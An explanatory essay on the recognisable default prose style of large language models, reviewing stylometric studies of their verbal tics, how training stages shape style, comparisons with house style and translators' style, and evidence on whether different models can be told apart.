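# The default prose style of large language models, and whether companies cultivate it on purpose

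## How a language model comes to have a prose style

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who read a lot of their output come to recognise its rhythm and vocabulary, which stay somewhat similar whether the text is a cover letter or a translated novel. This default style, or house voice, appears when neither the user nor the developer has asked for a particular style, and an instruction can change it. It is much less clear whether the companies that build the models meant their prose to sound like this.

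Here is an invented example, a notice about a public library.

> The Harrow Lane library isn't just extending its hours — it's reimagining what a library can be. Starting in October, its doors will stay open until nine on weekdays, creating a genuinely welcoming space for students, shift workers, and families. A £40,000 grant from the council will fund the change, underscoring a deep commitment to access, connection, and community. This isn't about books. It's about belonging. Ultimately, the longer hours serve as a powerful reminder that small changes can make a truly meaningful difference.

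And here is the same news in plain prose.

From October, the Harrow Lane library will stay open until nine on weekdays so that students, families and shift workers can use it in the evening. The council is paying for this with a £40,000 grant.

The plain version has 40 words against 83, and it keeps everything that a reader could check.

The contrasts are gone. "Isn't just extending its hours" and "This isn't about books" both deny a claim nobody had made in order to introduce a grander one. Rhetoricians call this antithesis. In *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, the linguist Colin Gorrie notes that it has a respectable history, including Kennedy's "ask not", but complains that models use its least subtle form, with an explicit "not", and use it all the time. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study for the marketing company Graphite, put OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at twelve times the human rate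 for this sort of framing. That makes it a verbal tic, a word or construction that a model uses far more often than human writers do in the same kind of text. The tic also occurs in Mandarin, where *Not X, but When* (2026) examines it.

"Access, connection, and community" is a tricolon, a group of three parallel items. It is hard to say what "connection" adds, or why there is no fourth item. The plain version also has a list of three, but only because three groups of people want to use the library in the evening. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports an average of 7.13 tricolons per document in model text and 3.73 in text by human experts.

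Phrases like "creating a genuinely welcoming space" and "underscoring a deep commitment" are present participial clauses, added here to the end of a complete sentence to claim significance. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o used such clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, and the word "underscore" at 107 times the human rate. They also suspected that the model tends to produce "grandiose, if hollow, summative sentences", such as the last sentence of the library notice.

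The evidence on intensifiers is less complete. Druck found that Google's Gemini used them thirteen times as often as human writers. "Genuinely" is on most informal lists of words that suggest AI writing, including the one in the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham's *How do we know if writing is AI?* (2026). But according to the University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, nobody has yet rigorously studied the word.

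The em dash is the best-known sign of AI prose, and by now it is probably the least reliable. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted 10.62 em dashes per thousand words in essays by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against an average of 3.23 in eight published human essays. Meta's Llama models produced none. OpenAI's rate has since fallen sharply, and Druck puts GPT-6 Astra 88% below human writers. The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compared the magazine's own articles with versions by four companies' models. In the findings that the blogger John Gruber (2026) quotes, only Claude still used more dashes than people do. Any list of such habits goes out of date as companies retrain their models.

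### Where style can enter

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each stage gives style a chance to get in.

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the piece that came next becomes slightly more probable. The resulting base model has hardly any style of its own. Given the opening of a police report, it continues the report. But the mix of training texts determines which habits are common and which are rare. Freeburg argues, for example, that models got their dashes from Markdown, the simple markup for headings and bullet points that fills programmers' websites. Companies do not publish the proportions of the mix, so outsiders cannot check how much Markdown the models were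 trained on.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations with answers for it to imitate. Training makes those answers more probable, much as before, but the model now learns to reply to people instead of continuing documents. It also picks up the style of whoever wrote the examples, some of which may have come from language models. If the example answers all end with a summary, the model's will too.

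In preference tuning, a rater, either a person or another language model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This can change a model's style without anyone writing a rule about style. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, note that even a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. They also suspect that raters reward phrases that reject a weaker alternative because each looks careful in a single answer, and that raters never see dozens of them in the same long paper.

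Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers often use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would score an answer. Reinforcement learning then continues without the raters. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. At this stage the assistant learns from scores rather than from examples, so any trait that raises the score will spread, whether or not it makes the answer better. Length is the best-studied case. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and models that went through this training became wordier.

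The last place where a model's style can be shaped is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company or developer puts before the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects the prose only while it is there, but the effect can be large. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, once with a short instruction to continue a text and once with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. With the long prompt, its prose was closer to that of the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own prose with the short one.

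### How to measure a style

Stylometry is the measurement of style by counting features such as word frequencies, punctuation and grammatical constructions. To show what is distinctive about a model's style, these counts have to be compared with counts from human text of the same genre, because a word like "tapestry" sometimes appears in novels but almost never in news reports. Reinhart and colleagues took 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second chunk. GPT-4o used about twice as many nominalizations (nouns that come from verbs or adjectives, like "commitment") as the human authors and about half as many passives without an agent. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

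The choice of genre can reverse a finding. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted contrasts of the "not X, but Y" family in texts by three Claude models and by humans. In oratory, the models used 33.5 per ten thousand words and the human speakers 14.9. In informal question-and-answer writing, the humans used more, 8.2 against 1.3. The samples were small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres he tested, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, someone who had compared only chatbot answers with forum posts would have concluded that models avoid the construction.

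Automated searches can also count the wrong thing. Zamaraeva and colleagues searched computational linguistics papers from 2019 and 2026 for several kinds of contrast. "Rather than" is easy to find, and it rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per thousand words. The pattern "X, not Y" is harder to find reliably. A language model that checked the hits judged 94% of those from 2026 to be real contrasts, but only 38% of those from 2019, where a comma before "not" usually meant something else. The pattern rose fourfold in the raw counts, and roughly tenfold after discounting the false hits.

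Long tables of counts for individual features are hard to interpret. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a way of grouping the features, known as multidimensional analysis. He used a statistical technique, factor analysis, to find which of 67 features of English grammar and vocabulary rise and fall together from text to text. Each of the six resulting groups is called a dimension and is named for the kinds of text at its two ends.

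The first dimension runs from involved to informational. Involved text has many uses of "I" and "you", present-tense verbs, contractions, and verbs like "assume" or "believe" that report a state of mind. Informational text has more nouns, longer words and more adjectives. A chat between friends is near the involved end, and an encyclopedia entry is near the informational end. To place a text on the scale, an analyst adds up its standardised counts for the involved features and subtracts those for the informational ones. The library notice would get a mixed score because its four contractions count as involved, while the long nouns "commitment" and "connection" count as informational.

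Milička and colleagues used these dimensions on 16 models, with the same method of giving a model the start of a human text and comparing its continuation with the author's. Most of the models drifted towards the informational end. But the human authors drifted that way too, by 1.5 points on average between the first part of a text and the second, so a raw difference would be misleading. The researchers therefore divided it by a measure of how much human texts vary within themselves. For each dimension:

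b = average of (human second part − model's continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

A score near zero means the model kept to the author's register. A model's overall distance from human writing is the length of the vector of its six scores. Simpler counts agree with the scores on the first dimension. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in models' essays as in people's, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives.

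The remaining method is to give the features to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts by source. Reinhart and colleagues used one to identify the author of each text from seven candidates, a human and six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes confused larger and smaller versions of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the machine texts as human, but 9.8% of the human texts as machine-written, which could lead to false accusations.

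A classifier's accuracy depends on the score it requires before calling a text machine-written. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which takes every possible threshold into account. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.75 with five yes-or-no questions about formatting, such as whether a text contains bold type or a typographic dash. With 97 such features, the average over 17 models was 0.983.

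That is a very high figure, and none of the 97 features concerns word choice. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all the spaces and line breaks, the average fell to 0.889, so part of the signal had come from layout. Two sets of texts can produce a high AUROC without differing in anything a reader would call prose style. The grammatical evidence from Reinhart and colleagues is better evidence of a difference in style, because their classifier used no formatting and still told a single model from human writers with 93% to 98% accuracy in most cases.

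Even a perfect classifier could not show why a model writes the way it does. The phrase "a genuinely welcoming space", for example, could have several causes. The company may have written in its instructions that the assistant should sound warm. Raters may have kept choosing the warmer of two answers until warmth became a habit, though nobody had asked for it. Or the model may have picked up the style from press releases on the web, without anyone at the company thinking about it. The sentence would be the same in each case, so telling them apart requires looking at what companies wrote down that they wanted and at how a model's prose changed from one stage of training to the next.

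## House style, translator's style and house voice compared

Publishers make their writers follow a house style, and translators leave traces of their own habits in the novels they translate. A language model's default prose looks a little like both. If it is a house style, somebody at the company decided on it, but if it is more like a translator's style, it may consist of habits that nobody quite chose.

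House style means the written rules on usage and tone that an organisation applies to everything it publishes. A translator's style is the set of recurring choices that distinguish one human translator's work across different source authors. The house voice is a language model's default style. An organisation writes down its house style before the texts it applies to are written, while the other two are patterns that someone has to find in finished texts.

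| | House style | Translator's style | House voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a written version exist? | Yes, the style guide | No, though translators can explain some of their choices | Not of the habits themselves, though some companies publish the tone they want |
| Who answers for it? | The organisation and its editors | The translator | Unsettled: one company trains the model and someone else often publishes the text |
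| What is it for? | Consistency between writers | It varies, and the translator may not be aware of it | Unclear |
| Can someone suspend it for one text? | Yes, an editor can | Partly | Partly, with an instruction |
| Does it yield to the author's style? | Mostly, outside spelling and punctuation | Usually | Incompletely, even on request |

### Rules that editors enforce

Many American newspapers follow the Associated Press Stylebook, which leaves out the comma before "and" in a simple list. Many book publishers follow The Chicago Manual of Style, which includes it. Someone who writes for both a newspaper and a university press will see editors punctuate the same list both ways, so a reader can't learn anything about the writer from whether the comma is there.

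Changes to the rules also have known dates. AP's editors dropped the hyphen from "e-mail" in 2011 and the capital from "Internet" in 2016, and anyone who disliked either change knew who had made it.

Copy editors enforce house style, and they can make exceptions. The first edition of the Chicago manual, from 1906, states that the rules "must be applied with a certain degree of elasticity". If a novelist wants to keep her unusual hyphens, the copy editor can allow it and record the exception on the book's style sheet so that the proofreader doesn't undo it.

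These guides leave a great deal to the writer. Two columnists on the same paper can follow every rule and still sound very different, because no rule sets their average sentence length or how often they use contrasts. The guides' advice on tone is mostly general, such as to avoid jargon. They largely don't regulate the habits that distinguish a model's prose. A copy editor checking each of GPT-4o's many uses of "underscore" against AP's rules would have no reason to change any of them.

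### Baker's thumb-print

The translation scholar Mona Baker began *Towards a Methodology for Investigating the Style of a Literary Translator* (2000) with an anecdote about a Czech author. When someone complained that he had changed his style, he replied that he had changed his translator. Baker pointed out that her field associated style with original writing and that scholars asked whether a translation conveyed the author's style. She wanted to know whether individual translators have distinctive styles of their own.

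Baker called a translator's style "a kind of thumb-print". Wallaert quotes her definition in *The Elephant in the Dark*. It includes visible decisions, such as which books to translate and whether to add footnotes, but Baker was mainly interested in recurring habits of language and set one-off interventions aside. Gabriela Saldanha (2020), in *The Translator*, adds that Baker considered these habits "largely beyond the conscious control of the writer" and thought that readers mostly register them without noticing.

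If style consists of recurring habits, researchers can measure it by counting them. Baker compared Peter Bush's and Peter Clark's translations into English by average sentence length and type/token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). The two translators differed a lot, but they had translated different authors from different languages, so she could not rule out that the differences came from the originals.

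Later researchers had better tools but still struggled to separate a translator's style from the author's. In 2012 Jan Rybicki tried Delta, a technique that attributes authorship from the most frequent words. Saldanha reports that the translations clustered by author, and that Rybicki could identify the translator only when he compared works by the same author. Researchers looking for a model's style in translated novels will probably have similar trouble.

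Bush's practice also challenges the idea that such habits are unconscious. English writers can leave out "that" after "said" or "told", whereas the Spanish equivalent is compulsory. Maeve Olohan and Baker found that translators into English keep the optional "that" more often than other writers of English do, and attributed this to a subconscious tendency to spell things out. Bush leaves it out unusually often. Counting the omissions could not show whether they were deliberate, but he told Saldanha in an interview that this was "a very conscious thing" and that he pays particular attention to it when he edits.

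Wallaert's more basic complaint is that researchers choose a feature to count before they have read the books. They end up like the men in Rumi's story who touch an elephant in the dark and each describe a different animal. Wallaert suspects that a translator's style may lie in the unique choices that Baker's method discards. The criticism seems fair for studies of literary artists, but it has less force for the house voice, where the complaint is about repetition and few readers would object to a single "underscoring".

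### Saldanha's requirements

Saldanha's doctoral thesis, *Style of translation* (2005), compared Bush with Margaret Jull Costa. Both translate Spanish and Portuguese fiction into English, so differences between source languages mattered much less than they had for Bush and Clark. Jull Costa used more italics for emphasis than Bush did, and more than is typical of translations from Portuguese. Bush kept more words in the original language. Saldanha concluded that such habits came partly from how each translator saw their role in relation to their readers. Jull Costa, for example, put readability first.

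In 2011 Saldanha published a fuller definition, which Kenny and Winters (2020), in *Machine translation, ethics and the literary translator's voice*, quote and use. A translator's style is a "way of translating" that meets five requirements:

- Readers feel that they can recognise it across a range of translations by the same translator.
- It distinguishes the translator's work from that of others.
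- It forms a coherent pattern of choices.
- It is "motivated", which here means that it has a discernible function.
- The author's style, the source text's style and the constraints of the languages are not enough to explain it.

Some scholars no longer require a translator's style to differ from other translators' styles. Kenny and Winters (2024), in *Customization, Personalization and Style in Literary Machine Translation*, object that this requirement would prevent two translators from having the same style, or even sharing parts of one. They now prefer a broader definition from literary studies, which treats style as an "ensemble of formal features" that researchers can observe in a text. Sun, in *Towards a more comprehensive theoretical framework for translator style*, also drops the need to compare translators, and adds that a translator's style can change over time.

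A translator's style does not have to override the author's. Jull Costa used no emphatic italics in *The Double*, her translation of a novel by José Saramago, who used very few typographical devices himself. At the other extreme, Yorgos Himonas found the style of Hamlet pompous and outdated and replaced it with his own laconic one when he translated the play into Greek, according to another scholar's study that Saldanha describes.

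### Could a language model meet them?

A model's own writing probably meets two of the five requirements, being recognisable and independent of the source. Evidence on the other three is patchy or missing, and all five need separate tests for translation.

The classifier of Reinhart and colleagues could usually pick the right author out of seven, but this is only indirect evidence of recognisability, which depends on what readers feel. The requirement also assumes that we know what "the same translator" is. OpenAI has put many different models behind the name ChatGPT, and its models' use of em dashes has fallen sharply. Sun's definition allows for a person who gradually tires of a word, but it is a stretch to apply it to a company that replaces one model with another overnight. It is safer to treat each version as a separate translator and then check how much it resembles its predecessor.

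How distinctive a model is depends on what it is compared with. The counts in several genres separate models from human writers. Separating one model from another is harder, since the classifier often confused models of the same family. There is also some evidence against distinctiveness in translation. *Missing the human touch?* (2025), a study of Chinese online fiction, reports that GPT-4's translations closely mirrored human ones in vocabulary, syntax and content. A model with a strong voice in its own essays could therefore have only a faint one when it translates.

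A collection of verbal tics doesn't necessarily form a coherent pattern, though some of these seem to belong together. Abstract nouns and trailing participial clauses both pack more information into a sentence, which fits Milička and colleagues' finding that most models drift towards informational prose. But contractions and intensifiers are more typical of speech, and the library notice had plenty of both. Perhaps all of these habits help a text sound important. Testing that would require checking whether their frequencies rise and fall together across texts by one model, and whether readers see them as parts of a single manner.

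In Saldanha's definition, a "motivated" feature needs only a discernible function, not a mind with motives. Emphatic italics, for example, show the reader where the stress falls. A contrast corrects a false belief if somebody holds it. Nobody did in the library notice, so the contrast there corrected nothing, though it may still have added emphasis. A tic could also have spread because raters liked it, which would explain its origin without making it useful to the reader.

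Saldanha could interview her translators about their reasons. A researcher can also ask a model about its reasons, but the answer is more generated text and weak evidence of what caused the style. This matters when praising or blaming the style. *From Style, through Ethics, to the Political* (Saldanha, 2026) argues that critics should not call a stylistic choice ethical or political without considering its context and motivation. For a model, much of that context lies with the people who trained it.

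Showing that a model's habits don't come from the source text requires an experiment. One model would translate several authors, and several human translators would translate the same books. A habit that appeared in the model's translations of every author, but in few of the human translations, would be good evidence that the model has its own style. If all the human translators shared the habit, it would more likely come from the originals or the target language.

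Text that a model writes itself has no original, but the continuation test by Reinhart and colleagues comes close to this experiment. GPT-4o used present participial clauses more often than the authors did in their own continuations, so the authors' style cannot explain the excess.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an insurance firm publishes a chatbot's unedited prose on its website until all its pages sound alike. The firm is responsible for what the pages promise, and its customers may well come to associate it with that way of writing. But it has no house style in the sense defined here, because it has no rules that a new employee could learn or an editor could enforce. When the chatbot's developer replaces the model, the firm's prose will change without anyone at the firm deciding to change it, much as the Czech author's prose did when he changed translators. The chatbot's way of writing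 would become a house style if the firm wrote down its habits and made its human staff follow them too.

Kenny and Winters studied a harder case, that of a translator who edits machine translation (MT) output. The translator, Hans-Christian Oeser, has translated more than 160 works of literature into German. They distinguish his textual voice, which is his presence in the translation itself, from his contextual voice, which comes through in comments about the translation. They also discuss whether machines have voices. Kristiina Taivalkoski-Shilov, whose work they build on, wrote that "each MT system also has a voice", though readers usually receive it as noise. Kenny and Winters draw from her work the worry that using a single system for many authors could make them all sound more alike.

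The researchers took a 1,370-word chapter from F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Beautiful and Damned*, which Oeser had translated without a machine in 1998. They ran it through the machine translation service DeepL and asked him to bring the result up to his usual standard without looking at his old version. Then they compared the texts sentence by sentence. They ignored corrections of plain errors, which any competent editor would have made, and looked for three of his known habits: inverted word order, colloquial dialogue and elevated vocabulary.

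Oeser kept DeepL's wording in 36 places where his 1998 version had shown one of these habits. For example, he left "Mondlicht", the ordinary word for moonlight, where he had once written the more poetic "Mondenschein". In 38 other places he changed DeepL's wording toward his own style, and 21 of those changes restored what he had written in 1998. So the 1998 version had 57 instances of the habits (36 + 21) and the new one had 38, a drop of a third. Kenny and Winters call this a crude calculation and tentatively conclude that DeepL had somewhat dampened his voice.

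Even that claim may be too strong. In *Duel with DeepL*, Oeser (2020) suggests that his vocabulary had become poorer over the intervening two decades, which would have affected an unaided translation as well. Kenny and Winters picked this chapter because the 1998 version was particularly dense with his typical features, so a fresh translation would probably have had fewer of them, with or without machine translation.

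They dealt with the lapse of time in a second study, of a Christopher Isherwood novel that a German publisher had commissioned Oeser to translate. He put the whole book through DeepL in less than seven hours and then revised nearly every sentence, a process he calls "painstaking retranslation". His revision restored his own style on at least one small point. He says he has a habit of writing "weshalb" for "why" instead of the more common "warum". Kenny and Winters found no "weshalb" in DeepL's draft and 19 in his finished text, each replacing a "warum". That is 18 per 100,000 words, compared with 24 in twelve of his other recent translations and 7 in books originally written in German.

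Oeser asks whose work such a book is, and whether DeepL or the publisher might dispute his claim to it. He got his usual fee, but only because nobody knew what he was doing. The definitions cannot settle the copyright, but a critic can use them to attribute the style piece by piece: "weshalb" is Oeser's, and "Mondlicht" is at least partly DeepL's, although he let it stand. Oeser describes the pull of the draft as creative energy "channelled along predefined paths". The DeepL of 2019 was a specialised translation system, so his example doesn't measure a chatbot's house voice, but the same sentence-by-sentence method would work on a chatbot's draft.

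The remaining case is a text that shows the model's usual tics even though the model had a firm's style guide in its instructions. If the guide covers only spelling, capitals and commas, the model may have followed it perfectly. The text then has both house style and house voice, because the guide doesn't cover how often to use a tricolon. If the guide forbids em dashes and the model uses them anyway, it has failed to follow an instruction. The word "default" then fits badly, since an instruction can change a default.

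The firm could try to close the gap by limiting how often a phrasing appears, such as one "not X, but Y" per page. Publishers have seldom needed such a rule for human writers, because a copy editor who noticed the repetition would cut it.

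## Whether models share one voice or each have their own

If an insurance firm replaces its chatbot with one from a rival developer, its customers may notice little change in the prose, although a computer program could probably tell the two chatbots apart. Linguists who compare models with human writers find that most models depart from human prose in similar directions. Yet computer scientists have trained classifiers that identify which model wrote a text with accuracies above 95%. Both findings can be true because the differences between models can be small compared with their distance from human writers, but still consistent enough for a classifier to detect.

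### The same direction away from people

Reinhart and colleagues tested four assistants, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, and all four overused the same constructions. They used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalizations at one and a half to two times. They also overused "that" clauses as subjects ("That the library matters is clear"). GPT-4o and the larger Llama assistant overused some of the same words too, including "palpable", "intricate" and "camaraderie", which GPT-4o used at 162 times the human rate and the Llama assistant at 24 times.

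On other features, the two companies' models differed from human writing in opposite directions. The GPT-4o models joined clauses with words like "and" less often than people do, while the Llama models did so more often. The GPT-4o models used words like "barely" and "nearly" more often than people do, and the Llama models used them less often. A list of tics compiled from one company's models may therefore be wrong about another's.

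If models share a voice, a classifier trained to detect it in some models should also detect it in others. Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5, a model absent from the training data. The classifiers trained on text from assistants did better than chance, but much worse than they had on models in the training data. The genre had changed as well as the model, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from a difference in voice.

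Six models from two companies are a narrow basis for generalising about models. The sixteen that Milička and colleagues measured included models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as well. Besides moving towards informational prose, most of them moved towards what Biber called explicit reference. They spelled out what they were referring to, often in relative clauses, where people relied more on words like "here" and "yesterday". The models matched people worst on this dimension. Most also became less abstract on another dimension, which depends largely on passives. This agrees with GPT-4o's shortage of passives in the other experiment. The models matched people much better on how narrative a text was.

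A few models reproduced the authors' style closely. The best, the Llama 3.1 base model, drifted about as little as people do between two halves of a text. So the shared direction is a strong tendency but not inevitable.

The researchers repeated the experiment in Czech, which makes up a tiny share of the models' training text, using a Czech version of Biber's method with eight dimensions. On six of them, the models again mostly shifted in the same direction. Their Czech text kept to one topic more, addressed the reader less and expressed less attitude than the human authors' text.

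The drift also looked much larger than in English. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, and even the worst English scores were barely higher. But the comparison is rough, because the scores are divided by a standard error that shrinks as a collection of texts grows, and a vector of eight scores tends to be longer than one of six. The safer finding is that the models drift in a common direction, though this may come partly from English, since they learned mostly from English text.

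### Telling the models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a neural network on 10,000 answers from each. The network identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time with two models, where guessing would give 50%.

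Some of the signal is trivial. The first word or piece of a word alone gave about 50% accuracy, partly because ChatGPT often began with "Certainly". When the researchers replaced all the words with "xxx" and left only the headings, lists and other formatting, accuracy was still 73.1%. But the models could still be told apart without these clues. In a test with four smaller models, asking for plain text reduced accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 91.4%.

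In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight newer models, each from a different family, and removed clues to which model wrote each answer in stages. They trained a simpler classifier on about 640 answers per model, so the figures below are best compared within each column rather than between the two.

| What the classifier had to work with | Sun and colleagues: five models, chance 20% | Modarres and colleagues: eight models, chance 12.5% |
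|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 81.4% |
| Words without formatting or punctuation | 95.1% | 67.0% (openings and endings also trimmed) |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | not tested |
| Full paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, then trimmed and stripped to words | not tested | 55.9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | not tested |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | not tested |

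The result for words in random order is the strongest evidence about vocabulary. Shuffling destroys the syntax, so the network must have relied on how often each model used each word. Even very common words helped, since Claude used "the" and "and" much less than the other models.

The figures for paraphrase and translation don't prove that a prose style survives rewriting. Sun and colleagues used a single model, GPT-4o mini, for all the rewriting, then trained new classifiers on the results. Much of what those classifiers detected was probably content, such as how detailed an answer was. Sun and colleagues also conclude that meaning matters more here than exact word choice. But some wording does survive a paraphrase. Modarres and colleagues could still identify 68.2% of the paraphrased answers from patterns of words and letters alone.

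The differences shrink when the task leaves a model less freedom. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the right model for 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, but for only 35.9% of texts the models had rewritten from someone else's. A source text fixes most of the content and some of the wording, so models may well sound more alike when they edit or translate than when they write from scratch.

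The grammatical habits that distinguish models from one another in English also carry over poorly to Chinese. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to identify models by the grammar and vocabulary patterns in their English answers, then tested it on the same models' Chinese answers. It was right 16.8% of the time, barely above chance. Classifiers that used layout or content did better, at 35.0% and 40.2%.

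Models from the same company often differ in style. When Milička and colleagues grouped models by their scores on Biber's dimensions, models from the same company usually fell into different groups. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier did tend to confuse models from the same company, but probably because those models differed only in size, whereas the OpenAI models in Milička and colleagues' study ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. Modarres and colleagues' results for Meta fit this explanation. Their classifier told the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 apart only 61.4% of the time, but told the large version apart from Llama 4 Maverick 72.1% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

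Models seem to keep some of these differences even while imitating a person. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that when six models imitated individual human reviewers, their reviews formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so this is weaker evidence than a classifier's accuracy.

### Many small differences

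A made-up example shows how both results can be true. On a scale for one feature, such as the rate of participial clauses, human writers average 0, model A's texts average 2.0, and model B's texts average 2.3. Each model's texts vary around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both models are far from human writers and close to each other.

Suppose someone has to guess from this feature alone which of the two models wrote a text. The best rule is to attribute every text above the midpoint between the two averages, 2.15, to B. The midpoint is 0.15, or 0.75 standard deviations, from each average. If the values follow a bell curve, 77% of them fall on the same side of the midpoint as their model's average, so the guess is correct 77% of the time.

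With ten features of the same strength, all independent of each other, the guesser can add them up. The gap between the models grows tenfold, but the random variation grows only by the square root of ten, because high values on some features offset low values on others. For n features:

accuracy = Φ(√n × 0.3 ÷ (2 × 0.2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its average. For n = 1 this gives Φ(0.75), or 77%, and for n = 10 it gives Φ(2.37), or 99%. In both cases, the models are 2.0 and 2.3 away from the human average on every feature, and the gap between them is less than a sixth of the distance from the human average to the nearer model.

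Real features overlap. For example, a text with many nominalizations usually has long words too. If every pair of the ten features had a correlation of 0.3 within each model's texts, accuracy would be about 89%. Classifiers make up for the overlap by using thousands of features. A human reader probably keeps track of only a few, which would explain why the researchers at Carnegie Mellon did so much worse than their own program.

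Sun and colleagues found that Grok's answers resemble ChatGPT's, but that a classifier can still reliably tell the two apart. A classifier trained on both models distinguished their answers 97.7% of the time. Another, trained on ChatGPT and four other models but not Grok, had to assign each of Grok's answers to one of those five, and it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. "Human" wasn't an option, so the second result shows only which of the five Grok most resembled.

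*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) found both shared and model-specific patterns in one set of stories. The researchers took 10,272 short stories by human authors, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had five models write stories from the same prompts. They then described all the stories by features of plot, character, time and style. Without the style features, a classifier scored 93.2 out of 100 at separating people's stories from models' and 68.4 at identifying which of the six sources, people or one of the five models, wrote a story. With the style features, the second score rose to 77.3. These scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and gives each source equal weight.

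Choosing between two sources is easier than choosing among six, so those scores alone don't show that the models are close together. The models' stories are better evidence, because they formed a tight cluster apart from the human ones, which were more varied. Each model still had its own habits within the cluster. Claude's plots escalated unusually little, for example, and GPT-5.4 often used gossip as a plot device. These are mostly storytelling habits, so they support the general picture but are less direct evidence about the models' shared prose style.

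Linguists call the way a group uses language a dialect, and the way one person uses it an idiolect. In Scientific American in 2025, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka argued that chatbots have idiolects, which may change from one version to the next. The house voice is closer to a dialect, within which each model has its own idiolect. Like most dialects, it has no sharp boundaries, and some models show few of its features.

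### Similar ideas and similar prose

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued for a different kind of sameness, in which models come up with the same ideas. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

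Models repeated themselves a great deal. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Sometimes the wording was identical, as when two Qwen models, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered a request for a motto with "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

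Similar content doesn't imply similar style. The two versions of the library notice contain the same news, so their embeddings would probably be close, but nobody would think the same person wrote them. Conversely, a library notice and a vacuum cleaner review can share every verbal tic despite having no content in common.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked how much the similarity score responds to style. They compared pairs of answers on different topics. Pairs from the same model, which share its style, scored 0.111, and pairs from different models scored 0.109, so sharing a model added almost nothing to the score. Style might still matter more between answers on the same topic, but the researchers couldn't tell without human answers to compare.

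They also questioned the evidence about ideas. Two answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some convergence remains, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors for time that Jiang and colleagues shared with them.

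It was a cliché long before chatbots, though, and nobody knows how often people would choose it if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey, but suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

Modarres and colleagues' experiment links the two lines of research. They took half of their prompts from the same collection as Jiang and colleagues, and could still name the right model for more than 80% of the answers to those prompts. They also used the same embeddings, and with these alone they identified the model 66.0% of the time. Then, for each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted the average from each one, which is like subtracting 2.15 from both models' scores in the made-up example. This removed what the answers had in common and made the small differences between them easier to detect, so accuracy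 rose to 83.8%.

### Whether readers are only tired of it

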